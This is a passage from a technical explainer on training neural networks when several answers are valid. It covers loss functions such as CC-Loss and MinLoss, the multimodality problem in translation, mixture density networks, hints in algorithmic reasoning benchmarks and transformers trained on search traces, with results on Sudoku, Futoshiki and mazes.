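Shuffling a list is harder still. Each of the *n* items can go in any position but can appear only once, so a model that fills all positions in one step succeeds with probability *n*!/*n*^*n*, which is under 4% for five items. Filling two positions per step slows the decline, but accuracy still falls toward zero as the list grows.

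### Adding up the loss over every valid answer

Giving the network all *K* valid answers as targets and adding up the cross-entropy losses changes little. The gradient for each valid answer becomes *Kpₖ* − 1, which is zero at the same even split as before.

In Lemma 1, Nandwani and colleagues also prove that such a sum gives a wrong estimate of how often the network fails. The proof assumes that the training data list all *K* valid answers for each input, and it uses the zero-one loss, which is 0 if the prediction equals the target and 1 if it doesn't. The true error is the share of inputs whose prediction lies outside the valid set.

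- A correct prediction equals one target and misses the other *K* − 1, so its summed loss is *K* − 1.
- A wrong prediction misses all of them, so its summed loss is *K*.

If each puzzle has five solutions, a network that solves every puzzle has a true error of 0 but an average summed loss of 4. More data would not bring that loss closer to 0, so the summed loss is an inconsistent estimator of the true error.

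Taken alone, the lemma proves less than it seems to. The two cases above combine into one equation:

average summed loss = true error + (average *K* − 1)

The term in brackets depends on the puzzles, not the network, so the network with the lowest summed loss also makes the fewest errors. Someone who could minimise the zero-one loss directly would therefore do no worse by summing it.

The argument for summing fails in practice for two reasons. First, the zero-one loss is flat almost everywhere and has no useful gradient, so researchers train with cross-entropy instead. With cross-entropy, the extra terms do depend on the network. They grow as it becomes more confident in a single valid answer, which produces the 0.5s in the example. Second, data sets often list only some of the valid answers, so a correct prediction missing from the list counts as a failure. Nandwani and colleagues then designed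 and tested losses that require a prediction to match only one of the listed answers.

### The multimodality problem in translation

Machine translation researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to predict all the words of a sentence at once. In *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Gu, Bradbury and colleagues named it the multimodality problem, after the modes, or separate peaks, of a probability distribution. "Thank you" can become "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German. A model that predicts each word independently can't allow both without also allowing "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön". Gu and colleagues compare such a model to a panel of translators who each supply one word without knowing what the others chose.

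They had the model first predict how many German words each English word produces. This narrows the options, but both translations of "Thank you" can have the same word counts. They therefore also replaced the human translations in the training data with the output of an ordinary step-by-step translation model, the teacher. The teacher translates a given sentence the same way every time, so the input determines the output.

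Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019) tested this explanation in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*. They paired each English sentence from a set of European Parliament text with its German, French and Spanish translations, and the input didn't indicate which language to use. A step-by-step model trained on these data mostly kept to one language per sentence, while a factorised model mixed languages within a sentence.

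A second experiment, on English-to-German translation, used one teacher but varied how it produced the targets. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation.

| How the teacher produced the targets | BLEU of the factorised model |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 6.6 |
| Sampling from the top 10 candidates | 14.6 |
| Most probable word at each step | 18.9 |
| Beam search (keeps several partial translations and returns the best) | 19.5 |

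The same kind of model scored 11.4 when it learned from the original human translations. Random sampling may also have scored low because its targets were less faithful to the human data. But by Zhou and colleagues' measure, sampling from the 10 most probable words was about as faithful as taking the most probable word, and it still scored 4.3 points lower. That comparison supports the idea that consistent references help a factorised model, beyond the effect of their quality.

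### Averages under squared error

For numerical answers, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the usual loss is the squared difference between prediction and target. If *f* is the prediction and *t* the target, the average loss again splits into two terms:

average of (*f* − *t*)² = (*f* − average of *t*)² + variance of *t*

The best prediction is the average of the targets. If half the drivers pass an obstacle at −1 and half at +1, the best prediction is 0, which would steer the car into the obstacle. The 0.5s in Nandwani and colleagues' example are also averages, since (0, 1) and (1, 0) average to (0.5, 0.5).

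Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, showed this averaging with a simulated two-joint robot arm. The network had to find the joint angles that would put the hand at a given position. The arm could reach many positions with the elbow either up or down. Averaging the two elbow angles always gives a straight arm, so in those positions the hand ended up at the outer edge of its reach. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.0578 for an arm of length 1. Ambiguity in some inputs can apparently also make the answers to others worse. Errors were noticeable, though smaller, in positions with only one solution. In a simpler problem, Bishop also saw a poor fit where the answer was unique, and attributed it to the network having to fit one smooth function to all the data.

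Bishop's remedy was a mixture density network, which predicts several bell curves, each with a centre, a width and a probability. Training maximises the probability that the whole mixture gives to the recorded target. For the arm, he used two curves and, at test time, took the angles from the centre of the more probable one. The error fell to 0.0053. The two angles are independent within each curve, but the choice of curve links them, so the network can represent "both up" and "both down" without the combinations in between.

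Squared error also has a floor, similar to the ln *K* floor. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) splits the smallest possible loss into the variance within each mode and the variance between modes. For the drivers at −1 and +1, the variance within each mode is 0 and the variance between modes is 1. A network whose loss stays at 1 may therefore have learned to predict the average, 0, exactly.

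Recent robotics work confirms the failure but suggests that it's less common than researchers assumed. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, built four navigation tasks with several valid routes each. A network trained to predict a single route followed the invalid average and never succeeded. It also scored 0% on a real robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways. Another model, which had collapsed to one of the two ways during training, succeeded 85% of the time. On that task, the robot didn't need to learn both grasps as long as it carried out one of them properly.

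On the two navigation tasks with 16 routes, even models that represented nearly all the routes succeeded in only 37% to 52% of attempts. Datres and colleagues link the failures to the smooth functions that these models use to turn random noise into actions. Such a function passes through the space between two routes, so some samples land there.

By contrast, on standard simulated benchmarks, Datres and colleagues estimated an average of only 1.0 to 1.2 modes per situation, and plain regression stayed competitive. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared methods on 28 common benchmarks and traced the advantage of generative models mainly to noise added in training and to computing the action in several passes. So when a model that can represent several answers does better, the reason may not be that several answers were correct.

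### When the penalty does no harm

A single reference causes no lasting trouble if the input determines it and the network can learn the rule. Suppose, for example, that the reference for a Sudoku with several solutions is the one whose cells, read in order, form the smallest number. The puzzle determines this solution, but confirming it requires ruling out every smaller one, which can take far more work than finding just any solution. A network that can't do this work can't fully predict the references, so its best strategy is again to spread its probability over several solutions.

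Random references are also harmless for a model that generates step by step and has learned the distribution well. With the valid answers (0, 1) and (1, 0), it gives each value of the first digit a probability of 0.5. It then takes the digit it chose as input and gives the matching second digit a probability of 1. The loss is ln 2 for the first digit and 0 for the second. If two solutions differ in ten positions, the loss is ln 2 at the first of those positions and 0 at the other nine, and every sample is valid. Kang and colleagues' lower bound on the error also drops to zero when a diffusion model fills one position at a time. Generation is slower this way because the model has to run once for every position.

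All of this assumes enough data. With random references, no network can get an average loss below ln *K* on new inputs, but a large one can on its training set by memorising which answer each input got. A training loss well below ln *K* is a sign of memorisation. Each reference also shows only one valid answer, so an answer missing from the data may be invalid or may just not have come up. A network that has seen too few examples can't distinguish these cases, even if it generates its answers step by step.

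## When does training on one fixed trace work well?

If the input determines the reference trace and the network can learn the rule that produces it, training on the trace may even work better than training on the final answer alone.

One reason is that final answers don't reveal the method. You can't tell from a sorted list whether insertion sort or quicksort produced it. Veličković and colleagues point out that a small set of inputs and outputs may not be enough to identify an algorithm. A network trained on such a set can learn a pattern that works on 16 nodes but fails on 64. Hints, which are the algorithm's intermediate states, rule out many of these patterns because the network has to match them too.

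A trace also supplies many more targets per example. A depth-first search of 16 nodes gives 16 labels at the end, the parent of each node. If the search takes 30 steps and the trace records every node's colour at each step, the trace adds 480 more. Each of these should be easier to predict than the final answer. Veličković and colleagues tried to design the traces so that a graph network can get from one recorded step to the next in a single round of messages. For instance, textbook insertion sort moves an item back one place at a time until it fits. A graph network can compare the item with all the others at once, so the benchmark records only where the item ends up.

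However, the usual way of training on hints doesn't reliably bring these benefits. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2023) compared a standard network with and without hints on 18 of the benchmark's algorithms. It scored higher without hints on 12 of them, though some of the differences were within the noise. Minder and colleagues found that hints lowered one design's node accuracy for breadth-first search from 98.0% to 86.5% on random graphs of 1,600 nodes. Accuracy with hints had a standard deviation of 27 points across runs, so a few bad runs may explain most of that drop.

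A network can also get the right output without following the hints, in which case the trace has not taught it the procedure. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) reports that the benchmark's standard network learned the hints for insertion sort only weakly. Its hidden numbers often contained the sorted list before the recorded run had finished sorting.

### Learning to pick the lowest number

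The CLRS benchmark's rule of picking the lowest position number is harder to follow in some algorithms than in others. In breadth-first search, the network can apply the rule at each node separately, because a node's parent is the lowest-numbered neighbour that the search reached one step earlier. Depth-first search requires more coordination. The network has to find the current node's unvisited neighbours, compare their numbers, and send each one a signal for whether it is next.

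*Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) isolates this skill with star graphs, in which one central node connects to all the others. The outer nodes differ only in their numbers, and a depth-first search has to visit them in increasing order. A one-layer graph network trained on 2,000 stars labelled 96% to 100% of nodes correctly when it received the numbers. Without the numbers, it labelled only 53% to 64% correctly, because nothing else in the input distinguished the outer nodes.

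Including the numbers was not always enough. With the same input but two layers, accuracy fell to 57% on stars of 100 nodes. According to the paper, two rounds of messages mix information from the whole star into every outer node, which makes these nodes hard to tell apart.

Another difficulty is that the benchmark spaces the numbers evenly between 0 and 1, so neighbouring values are about 0.06 apart in a training graph of 16 nodes and 0.016 apart in a test graph of 64. A network that has learned to separate the training values may not separate the closer ones. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) proposes replacing the evenly spaced numbers with random ones in increasing order, for about half of the graphs in each training batch. The order of the nodes, and therefore the reference trace, stays the same. But the network trains on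 many different spacings, which should make it rely more on the order and less on particular values.

### A network that executes the algorithm exactly

The best results for fixed-trace supervision come from *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, which restricts what the network can compute. Ordinary graph networks carry long lists of continuous numbers from step to step, and small errors in them can build up. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network works with a small, fixed set of states instead. At each step:

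1. Every node and edge is in one of the allowed states, such as "discovered" or "finished" for a node.
2. Every node takes a message from exactly one sender, which it chooses mainly by state. Numbers such as positions and edge weights only decide between senders whose states are equally important.
3. The node's next state depends only on its current state and the message.
4. A separate component can add, move or increase numbers, for instance to keep track of distances. The states determine which of these operations it carries out.

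The second step suits the benchmark's rule well, because "Go to the unvisited neighbour with the lowest number" chooses by state and then breaks ties by number. The network still has to learn which states to look for, but its designers have already built in the number comparison.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained it on graphs of at most 16 nodes, with only 1,000 updates of the weights, and tested it on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. They compared it with two ordinary graph networks trained with hints. On the largest graphs, the averages over five training runs were:

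| Task | Better ordinary network, node accuracy | Better ordinary network, graph accuracy | Discrete network, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 23.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | 84.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Prim (cheapest connecting tree) | 66.8% | 0% | 100% |

A large graph usually has many valid depth-first trees, yet the network produced the reference tree every time. So having many correct solutions doesn't by itself make training on one fixed trace fail.

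The design also deals with the problem from the flow example, where a network trained on recorded states could reach unfamiliar ones at test time. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova supplied the recorded state throughout training too, but their network's states are discrete, so a correct step leads to exactly the state the algorithm would have produced. If every step is correct, the network never reaches an unfamiliar combination of state and message.

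With finitely many states and one message per node, there are only finitely many cases, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked them all by hand for their trained networks. They also confirmed that the networks used numbers only to break ties. Together these checks guarantee the right result on graphs of any size, which no test set could do.

Without the discrete states, the scores fell to or below those of the ordinary networks. The same design also never reached a perfect validation score on breadth-first search when trained without hints. Each run used the recorded trace to set the number of steps, even during testing.

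Some of the benchmark's algorithms don't fit the current design under these restrictions, because a node that receives messages from only one neighbour at a time can't average over all its neighbours in one step. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* describes a similar network for sorting, which learned from lists of 16 items and executed the algorithm perfectly on lists of 64 and 128. But it needed separate training targets for an extra node that carries information about the whole list. The paper concludes that such results may require building much knowledge about the algorithm into the network and its training. That is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce a known algorithm, but less useful if nobody knows in advance which operations the network will need.

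### Teaching a network what to ignore

Bevilacqua and colleagues kept an ordinary graph network and changed how it learns from the trace. Their method, Hint-ReLIC, relies on the fact that an algorithm often takes the same next step on different inputs. Bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring items and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, starts by comparing 2 with 1 on both [2, 1, 3] and [2, 1, 5, 3]. The 5 doesn't affect that step, so it shouldn't affect the network's prediction of it.

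To teach this, Bevilacqua and colleagues add irrelevant material to the training inputs. Suppose a depth-first search is about to go from node 2 to node 4. They can attach new nodes to node 4 and give them higher numbers than the existing nodes. Node 2 is still node 4's parent, and the search visits lower-numbered nodes first, so the recorded steps up to that point remain correct and they don't have to run the algorithm again.

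The network computes a list of numbers for each pair of a node and a possible parent. A contrastive loss then compares these lists between the original and the enlarged graph. If *s*(*w*) is the similarity between the list for the true parent in the original graph and the list for node *w* in the enlarged graph, the main part of the loss is

loss = −ln [ exp(*s*(true parent)) / Σ exp(*s*(*w*)) ]

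where the sum runs over all the other nodes. Lowering the loss makes the lists for the true parent more alike in the two graphs and less like the lists for every other node. The other nodes include any that a different valid search would have chosen as the parent, so this is a strict form of fixed-trace supervision.

The method helped most on algorithms where the standard network scored poorly. On the benchmark's larger test inputs, the score for heapsort rose from 32% to 95%, and the score for finding strongly connected components (groups of nodes that can all reach each other) rose from 39% to 77%. Hint-ReLIC also beat the network without hints on 15 of the 17 algorithms compared. This suggests that the hints contain useful information that the network doesn't learn from the standard loss.

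For depth-first search, a much simpler change was enough. The standard hints include a pointer from each node to its parent, and Bevilacqua and colleagues added the reverse pointer, from parent to child. The score rose from 39.7% to 100% in every training run, so they didn't apply the contrastive loss to this task.

A likely reason is that a depth-first search has to return to the parent when it has finished with a child. The ordinary pointer links each child to its parent, but the parent has no record of its children. The reverse pointer makes the link available at the parent as well as the child.

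The tie-breaking rule was the same before and after this change, so it can't have been the only obstacle. Other poor depth-first scores, such as the 0.0% of graphs on which Schutz and colleagues' standard network matched the reference, may also come partly from hints that make the procedure hard to follow. But reverse pointers don't always help. They lowered the score for binary search from 75% to 50%, and they didn't help with strongly connected components, even though that algorithm consists of two depth-first searches. The 100% also comes from dense graphs, where searches are shorter than in the sparse graphs that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used.

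### Matching every hint and still failing

A network can match every hint in its training set without learning the procedure, even when tie-breaking does not affect the hints. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained networks on breadth-first search with a single hint, the set of nodes reached so far. This set is the same however the algorithm breaks ties, so the loss never penalised a valid choice.

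The 6,000 training graphs had at most 16 nodes each, and 99% were at most five steps deep. The hardest test graphs were long chains of 16-node groups, with every node connected to all the others in its group. Of 23 training runs, 17 produced a network that was perfect on the longest chains. The other six networks worked correctly for a while and then marked nodes as reached before the search got there, which Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call a premature flood. All six had reproduced every hint on every training graph.

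The cause was an input that breadth-first search doesn't need. The network received each node's degree (its number of edges) divided by 8. This was below 1.38 for 99% of the training nodes but close to 2 or higher in the chains. These high values gradually pushed the network's hidden numbers toward those that stand for "reached". When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi set the input to 1.6 for every node, one of the networks flooded after 48 steps. At 3.0, it flooded after 2 steps.

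The training hints couldn't correct this drift because almost every search in the training set ended by the fifth step. Over so few steps, a network whose hidden values drift slowly fits the hints as well as one whose values stay constant.

Removing the degree from the input made all 23 runs exact on every test set, as did holding it at a typical value or adding 200 dense graphs to the training data. These remedies may not cover every case, since some of the benchmark's own networks don't receive the degree and still flooded, meaning they marked nodes as reached too early. Among runs that fit the hints on small graphs, flooding occurred on the longest chains in 3 of 7 runs for one design, 1 of 10 for another and none of 8 for a third. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could check their network case by case partly because it was limited to discrete states and so had no continuous hidden values that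 could drift.

### Transformers trained on search traces

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, produce a trace as text, one token (a word or symbol) at a time. In *Beyond A∗*, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained them on traces of A∗, a search algorithm for shortest paths. A∗ always continues from the position with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left. Ties are common in a grid maze, where every move covers the same distance. The trace lists each position that the search adds to its candidates or finishes with, along with both distances, and is followed by the shortest path.

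Lehnert and colleagues made one data set with a fixed tie-breaking rule and another with random tie-breaking. With the fixed rule, they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the output of A∗ exactly. The transformers trained on traces met this standard on more than 90% of new mazes, although the traces were thousands of tokens long. They were not given the rule, so they must have learned it from the examples.

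With 100,000 training examples or fewer, transformers trained only on the final paths did much worse than those trained on traces, even though the path-only answers were about ten times shorter. The smallest trace-trained network, with 15 million weights, beat a path-only network with 175 million. With enough examples, the path-only networks caught up with the weakest trace-trained one.

Training on traces also helped when ties were broken at random. This time Lehnert and colleagues drew 64 answers per maze and counted the maze as solved if any of them contained a shortest path. The percentages were higher than with the fixed rule, but the test was much easier, so the two results don't show whether random tie-breaking makes an algorithm harder to learn. Testing that would require training the same network on both kinds of trace and scoring both versions with the same validity check.

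Random tie-breaking did have one clear use, which was in training a network to search more efficiently than A∗. Lehnert and colleagues trained a network on randomised traces for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, so that it would produce different searches for the same puzzle. They then drew 32 answers per training puzzle, kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal solution, and trained the network further on these. This selection would not have worked with a network that had learned to give only one trace per puzzle. After three rounds, the network's searches were 26.8% shorter on average than those of A∗, and the share of test puzzles it solved optimally had risen from 90.8% to 93.7%.

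It's less certain that transformers benefit from traces because they learn the procedure. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), a pre-trained model learned from mazes that each had the correct final path but an A∗ trace from another maze. None of the traces it then produced were valid, but it still found correct paths in 98% of cases on two of the five kinds of test maze, where a model trained on the proper traces scored about 100%. On a third kind, it scored 77% against 99%. The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) suggests that a consistent pattern in the traces may help more than their meaning. But the result on the third kind of maze suggests that correct content still matters for at least some problems.

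Traces can also do harm when examples are very scarce. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* tests a small language model, Qwen-3-1.7B, on graphs of 10 nodes. With fewer than about 1,000 examples of the Bellman-Ford algorithm, the model made more errors in the final answer when trained on the intermediate steps than when trained on the final step alone. With more examples, the steps could help. Even Lehnert and colleagues' smaller training sets had tens of thousands of examples.

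### When a convention is cheap to learn

A tie-breaking convention adds little difficulty to training only if the learner can tell from the input which option the rule selects. Position numbers make this possible, as do the random edge weights that Georgiev and Liò used. The network must also be able to compute the choice, and a suitable design can matter more for this than the amount of data. On the star graphs, one layer and two layers gave very different results, although the rule and the examples were the same.

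The harm from training on one trace also depends on how much of the trace each choice affects. In breadth-first search, a wrong tie-break changes only one node's parent, because the search still reaches every node at the same step. In depth-first search, it changes where the search goes next and can alter much of the remaining trace. Suppose a network breaks each tie correctly with probability 0.99 and a trace contains 50 ties. In both algorithms, the chance of getting every tie right is about 61%. But breadth-first search has an average of only 0.5 wrong labels per trace, while one early mistake in depth-first search can make most of the later labels wrong.

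*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) gives some evidence that the two also differ in how quickly networks learn them. It trained the same small transformer on 50,000 breadth-first traces and, separately, on 50,000 depth-first traces, all from trees with 20 nodes. The tree determined the trace in both cases, but accuracy stayed low for many more rounds of training on the depth-first traces. *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (2025) proposes that an order for producing the parts of an answer is easier for transformers to learn when it requires fewer operations. The number of operations is only a rough guide, because the paper's experiments include an efficient order that is hard to learn.

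Sometimes the network doesn't need to learn the tie-breaking rule. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's network predicts only when the search reaches each node, which is the same under every such rule. Ordinary code then chooses each node's parent, taking the lowest-numbered neighbour that the search reached one step earlier. If the predicted times are correct, this reproduces the benchmark's answer exactly. The method doesn't carry over directly to depth-first search, which has to apply the rule at every step because each choice determines where the search goes next.

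## Does it help to accept any answer from a set of valid ones?

Accepting any of several valid answers usually helps a lot when the single reference is an arbitrary choice among them. Nandwani and colleagues used this approach to raise a network's solve rate on Sudokus with multiple solutions from 14% to 82%. However, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* that training on the single path given for each maze worked better than every method that used several paths, probably because the network could learn how the paths in the data set were chosen.

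### Turning a list of answers into a loss

Suppose the training data list *K* valid answers for an input, and the network gives answer *yⱼ* the probability *p*(*yⱼ*). The simplest loss adds up the cross-entropy for every listed answer:

sum = −Σ ln *p*(*yⱼ*)

As shown earlier, this loss favours an even split, which a factorised model turns into invalid mixtures.

*CC-Loss* adds up the probabilities before taking the logarithm:

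CC-Loss = −ln *Q*, where *Q* = Σ *p*(*yⱼ*)

*Q* is the total probability the network gives to the answers on the list, so CC-Loss doesn't depend on how the network divides it among them. In the walker example, a network with 0.05 on north and 0.95 on east had a loss of 3.00 when the reference was north, but its CC-Loss is 0 because both directions are valid. If the 0.95 is instead on south, which isn't valid, the CC-Loss is also 3.00.

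*Rethinking Structured Generation* (2026) derives the gradient of this loss with respect to the score of each option:

- for a valid option *k*: −*pₖ*(1 − *Q*)/*Q*
- for an invalid option *k*: *pₖ*

Training therefore raises the scores of valid options and lowers the others. The most probable valid option gets the largest increase, and the increases shrink as *Q* approaches 1. The paper also proves that CC-Loss is never higher than the loss on a single valid reference, because *Q* includes that reference's probability.

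Computing CC-Loss directly can cause numerical errors because the probability of a whole answer is so small. An untrained network gives each digit in a Sudoku cell a probability of about 1/9, so a grid of 81 cells has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷⁸. Nandwani and colleagues avoid these errors by working with logarithms and with the ratios between the answers' probabilities.

*MinLoss* uses only the listed answer with the lowest loss:

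MinLoss = the minimum over *j* of −ln *p*(*yⱼ*)

For each training example, the program computes the loss against every listed answer and updates the weights using only the lowest. It repeats the comparison each time the example comes up, so the target can change as the network changes.

Nandwani and colleagues prove that taking the minimum removes the inconsistency they found in the sum. With the zero-one loss and a complete list of solutions, the minimum is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is the share of training inputs that the network gets wrong.

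The three losses differ clearly for a factorised model with the valid answers (0, 1) and (1, 0):

| Probability of each digit of (0, 1) | Sum | CC-Loss | MinLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 4.82 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 9.23 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The sum rises as the model commits to one answer, while the other two losses fall. The gradient of CC-Loss is zero at the even split, so training can stall there. But the even split isn't a minimum, and if the probabilities for both digits slightly favour the same answer, training moves them further toward it. Nandwani and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that CC-Loss has the same problem as the sum for factorised models.

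### How the nearest answer can mislead training

MinLoss has a different weakness, which Nandwani and colleagues show with ten training points. Each has a position *x* and one or two valid labels:

| Position | Number of points | Valid labels |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 1 | 5 | 1 |
| *x* = −1 | 4 | 0 or 1 |
| *x* = −2 | 1 | 1 |

Answering 1 everywhere would be correct for all ten. The model is logistic regression, which gives label 1 the probability

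*P*(1) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*ax* + *b*)))

and learns *a* and *b*. It starts with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0, so it predicts 1 to the right of *x* = 0 and 0 to the left.

At *x* = −1 the starting probability of label 1 is 0.475. The loss is 0.74 for label 1 and 0.64 for label 0, so MinLoss picks 0 as the target for all four points there. The model then has to fit five 1s on the right, four 0s at −1 and a single 1 at −2. The best fit puts the boundary at *x* = −0.55. With this boundary, label 1 has a probability of about 0.34 at *x* = −1, so MinLoss still picks 0, and training has converged. The model gives label 1 a probability of only about 0.10 at *x* = −2, where it is the only valid label.

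At the start, the learner had only a slight preference among the valid answers for each of the four ambiguous points, but MinLoss turned that preference into a firm target. It selected each target without accounting for the effect on the point at −2.

CC-Loss doesn't get stuck here. Both labels are valid at *x* = −1, so *Q* is always 1 and those four points have no effect on training. The other six points all have label 1, so the model learns to answer 1 everywhere. Discarding the ambiguous points would give the same result.

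Nandwani and colleagues propose two methods that sometimes train on an answer other than the nearest. *I-ExplR*, short for informed exploration, weights the listed answers by the network's probabilities. If these are probabilities for whole answers, answer *yⱼ* has weight *p*(*yⱼ*)/*Q*, and the average update equals the gradient of CC-Loss.

*SelectR* trains a second network, the selector, to choose the targets:

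1. An older copy of the solver network makes a prediction for the puzzle.
2. The selector compares this prediction with the listed answers and gives each answer a probability.
3. The solver trains on the average loss over the answers, weighted by these probabilities.
4. The selector receives a reward for each answer, equal to the number of cells that match the solver's prediction. Reinforcement learning then shifts its probabilities toward answers with higher rewards.

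The reward favours the nearest answer, so SelectR should eventually behave much like MinLoss. Early in training, though, the selector's top choice differed from the nearest answer for 3% to 10% of the examples.

### Queens, Futoshiki and Sudoku

Nandwani and colleagues compared these methods on three kinds of puzzle, with networks that predict all cells at once:

- In N-Queens, the network has to place queens on a board so that none attacks another. Training used boards of 10 by 10 and tests used 11 by 11, each with five queens already in place. About 7% of the training puzzles had several solutions.
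- In Futoshiki, it fills a grid so that no number repeats in a row or column and certain neighbours satisfy "greater than" or "less than" signs. Training grids were 5 by 5 and test grids 6 by 6. About 17% of the training puzzles had several solutions.
- The Sudokus had 17 to 34 clues. Half had several solutions, about 14 on average, of which the training data listed at most five.

The first of three baselines picked one solution per puzzle at random and kept it throughout training, which is fixed-trace supervision without the intermediate steps. The second summed the loss over all listed solutions, and the third discarded every training puzzle with several solutions. An answer counted as correct only if the whole grid passed a validity check. The table gives the average percentage of puzzles solved over three runs, first for puzzles with one solution and then for puzzles with several.

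| Training method | N-Queens: one / several | Futoshiki: one / several | Sudoku: one / several |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed solution | 72.9 / 61.1 | 65.5 / 14.2 | 87.5 / 13.7 |
| Sum over solutions | 70.6 / 55.3 | 65.6 / 15.0 | 87.9 / 9.1 |
| Discard ambiguous puzzles | 75.1 / 66.9 | 67.6 / 19.1 | 89.2 / 66.4 |
| CC-Loss | 75.3 / 75.8 | 77.7 / 69.3 | 88.3 / 76.6 |
| MinLoss | 77.3 / 77.2 | 76.8 / 70.4 | 88.3 / 76.9 |
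| I-ExplR | 77.4 / 79.5 | 78.2 / 70.9 | 88.7 / 80.2 |
| SelectR | 79.7 / 79.7 | 78.0 / 71.6 | 88.7 / 81.7 |

(A table in the paper's appendix prints the columns for one fixed solution and for discarding puzzles the wrong way round, but the paper's text agrees with the numbers here.)

For Sudoku, removing the ambiguous puzzles, which made up half of the training set, raised accuracy on ambiguous test puzzles from 13.7% to 66.4%, so training on them was evidently harmful. But the improvement depended on when training stopped. A published network of the same design, trained on 180,000 single-solution puzzles, solved 94% of the single-solution test puzzles but only 24% of the ambiguous ones. Nandwani and colleagues explain that their network did better because they decided when to stop training by its performance on a validation set that included ambiguous puzzles.

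Accepting several answers added another 10 to 15 points for Sudoku. The gains for Futoshiki were larger, but some of them may come from a change in the mix of training puzzles. For the four set-based methods, Nandwani and colleagues also tuned the share of ambiguous puzzles, which were rare in Futoshiki and N-Queens. Half the Sudoku training puzzles were already ambiguous, so the Sudoku results are better evidence that the losses themselves help.

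The choice of set-based method mattered much less than using one at all. SelectR beat MinLoss overall in every run on every task, by 0.7 to 3.4 points. However, both SelectR and I-ExplR started from a network already trained with MinLoss or on single-solution puzzles, and the Sudoku runs then continued for another 10 to 12 hours. This earlier training may account for some of SelectR's advantage, and may also explain why I-ExplR scored higher than CC-Loss even though their average updates should be nearly the same.

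In some tasks, puzzles with only one solution also benefited. Compared with training on one fixed solution, SelectR gained about 12 points on these puzzles in Futoshiki and 7 in N-Queens. The gain in Sudoku was only about 1 point, which is within the noise. The Futoshiki and N-Queens results fit Bishop's robot-arm observation that ambiguity in some inputs seemed to make the answers to others worse.

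Sudoku accuracy declined as the number of solutions grew, although SelectR's declined least. One would expect this of factorised models, since solutions that differ in more cells are harder to keep apart. But puzzles with more solutions also had fewer clues, so the decline may come partly from having more cells to fill. Nandwani and colleagues note that having many solutions usually makes a problem easier for ordinary constraint solvers.

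### Mazes where one consistent path worked better

Shi and colleagues trained the Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that improves its answer by applying the same update repeatedly, to mark a shortest path between two points in a 30 by 30 maze. They used the same 1,000 training mazes throughout and varied only the training targets. Any shortest path counted as correct on the 1,000 test mazes.

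| Training target | Test mazes solved |
|---|---|
| The data set's own path | 91.6% |
| One random shortest path, fixed throughout | 53.1% |
| Eight random paths, as separate examples | 23.0% |
| Nearest of 8 random paths (MinLoss) | 64.2% |
| Nearest of 64 random paths (MinLoss) | 57.5% |
| Each cell's probability of being on a shortest path | 7.8% |
| Nearest of 8, then retrained on the network's own valid answers | 62.8% |

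The fairest baseline for the set-based methods is the random fixed path, because the paths come from the same kind of sampling. Accepting the nearest of 8 paths gained 11 points over this baseline. But training on the data set's own paths, also with only one path per maze, gave accuracy 27 points higher than the best set-based method. The procedure that generated those paths presumably breaks ties in a regular way that the network can learn from the map. When Shi and colleagues replaced the paths with random ones, they removed this regularity and accuracy fell by 38 points.

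Cell probabilities were the worst targets. If a maze has two equally likely routes around an obstacle, cells on both routes get a target of 0.5, so the network directly learns a blend of the two. Training on eight paths as separate examples has a similar effect, because the same maze appears with conflicting targets. With one random path per maze, the network can at least memorise which path goes with which training maze.

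It's less clear why 64 paths gave a lower score than 8, and Shi and colleagues don't explain it. With 1,000 test mazes, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the choice of test mazes is unlikely to account for the difference. But Shi and colleagues report only one trained network per alternative target, and another training run might give a different score. The drop from 64.2% to 62.8% after retraining is small enough to be noise.

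The network trained on random fixed paths failed on 469 mazes. When Shi and colleagues gave it 15 new attempts at each, with noise added to its internal numbers, it solved 145 of them at least once. A validity check that picked out these answers would raise its score from 53.1% to 67.6%, still far below 91.6%.

They also tested whether a consistent rule would help with Sudoku. They removed clues from the training puzzles until each had at least two solutions, then chose the target in different ways. Every solution that obeyed the rules of Sudoku counted as correct.

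| Training puzzles and targets | Test puzzles with one solution | Test puzzles with several |
|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles, one solution each | 86.0% | 99.3% |
| Clues removed, original solution as target | 60.4% | 49.8% |
| Clues removed, smallest solution as target | 35.1% | 70.4% |

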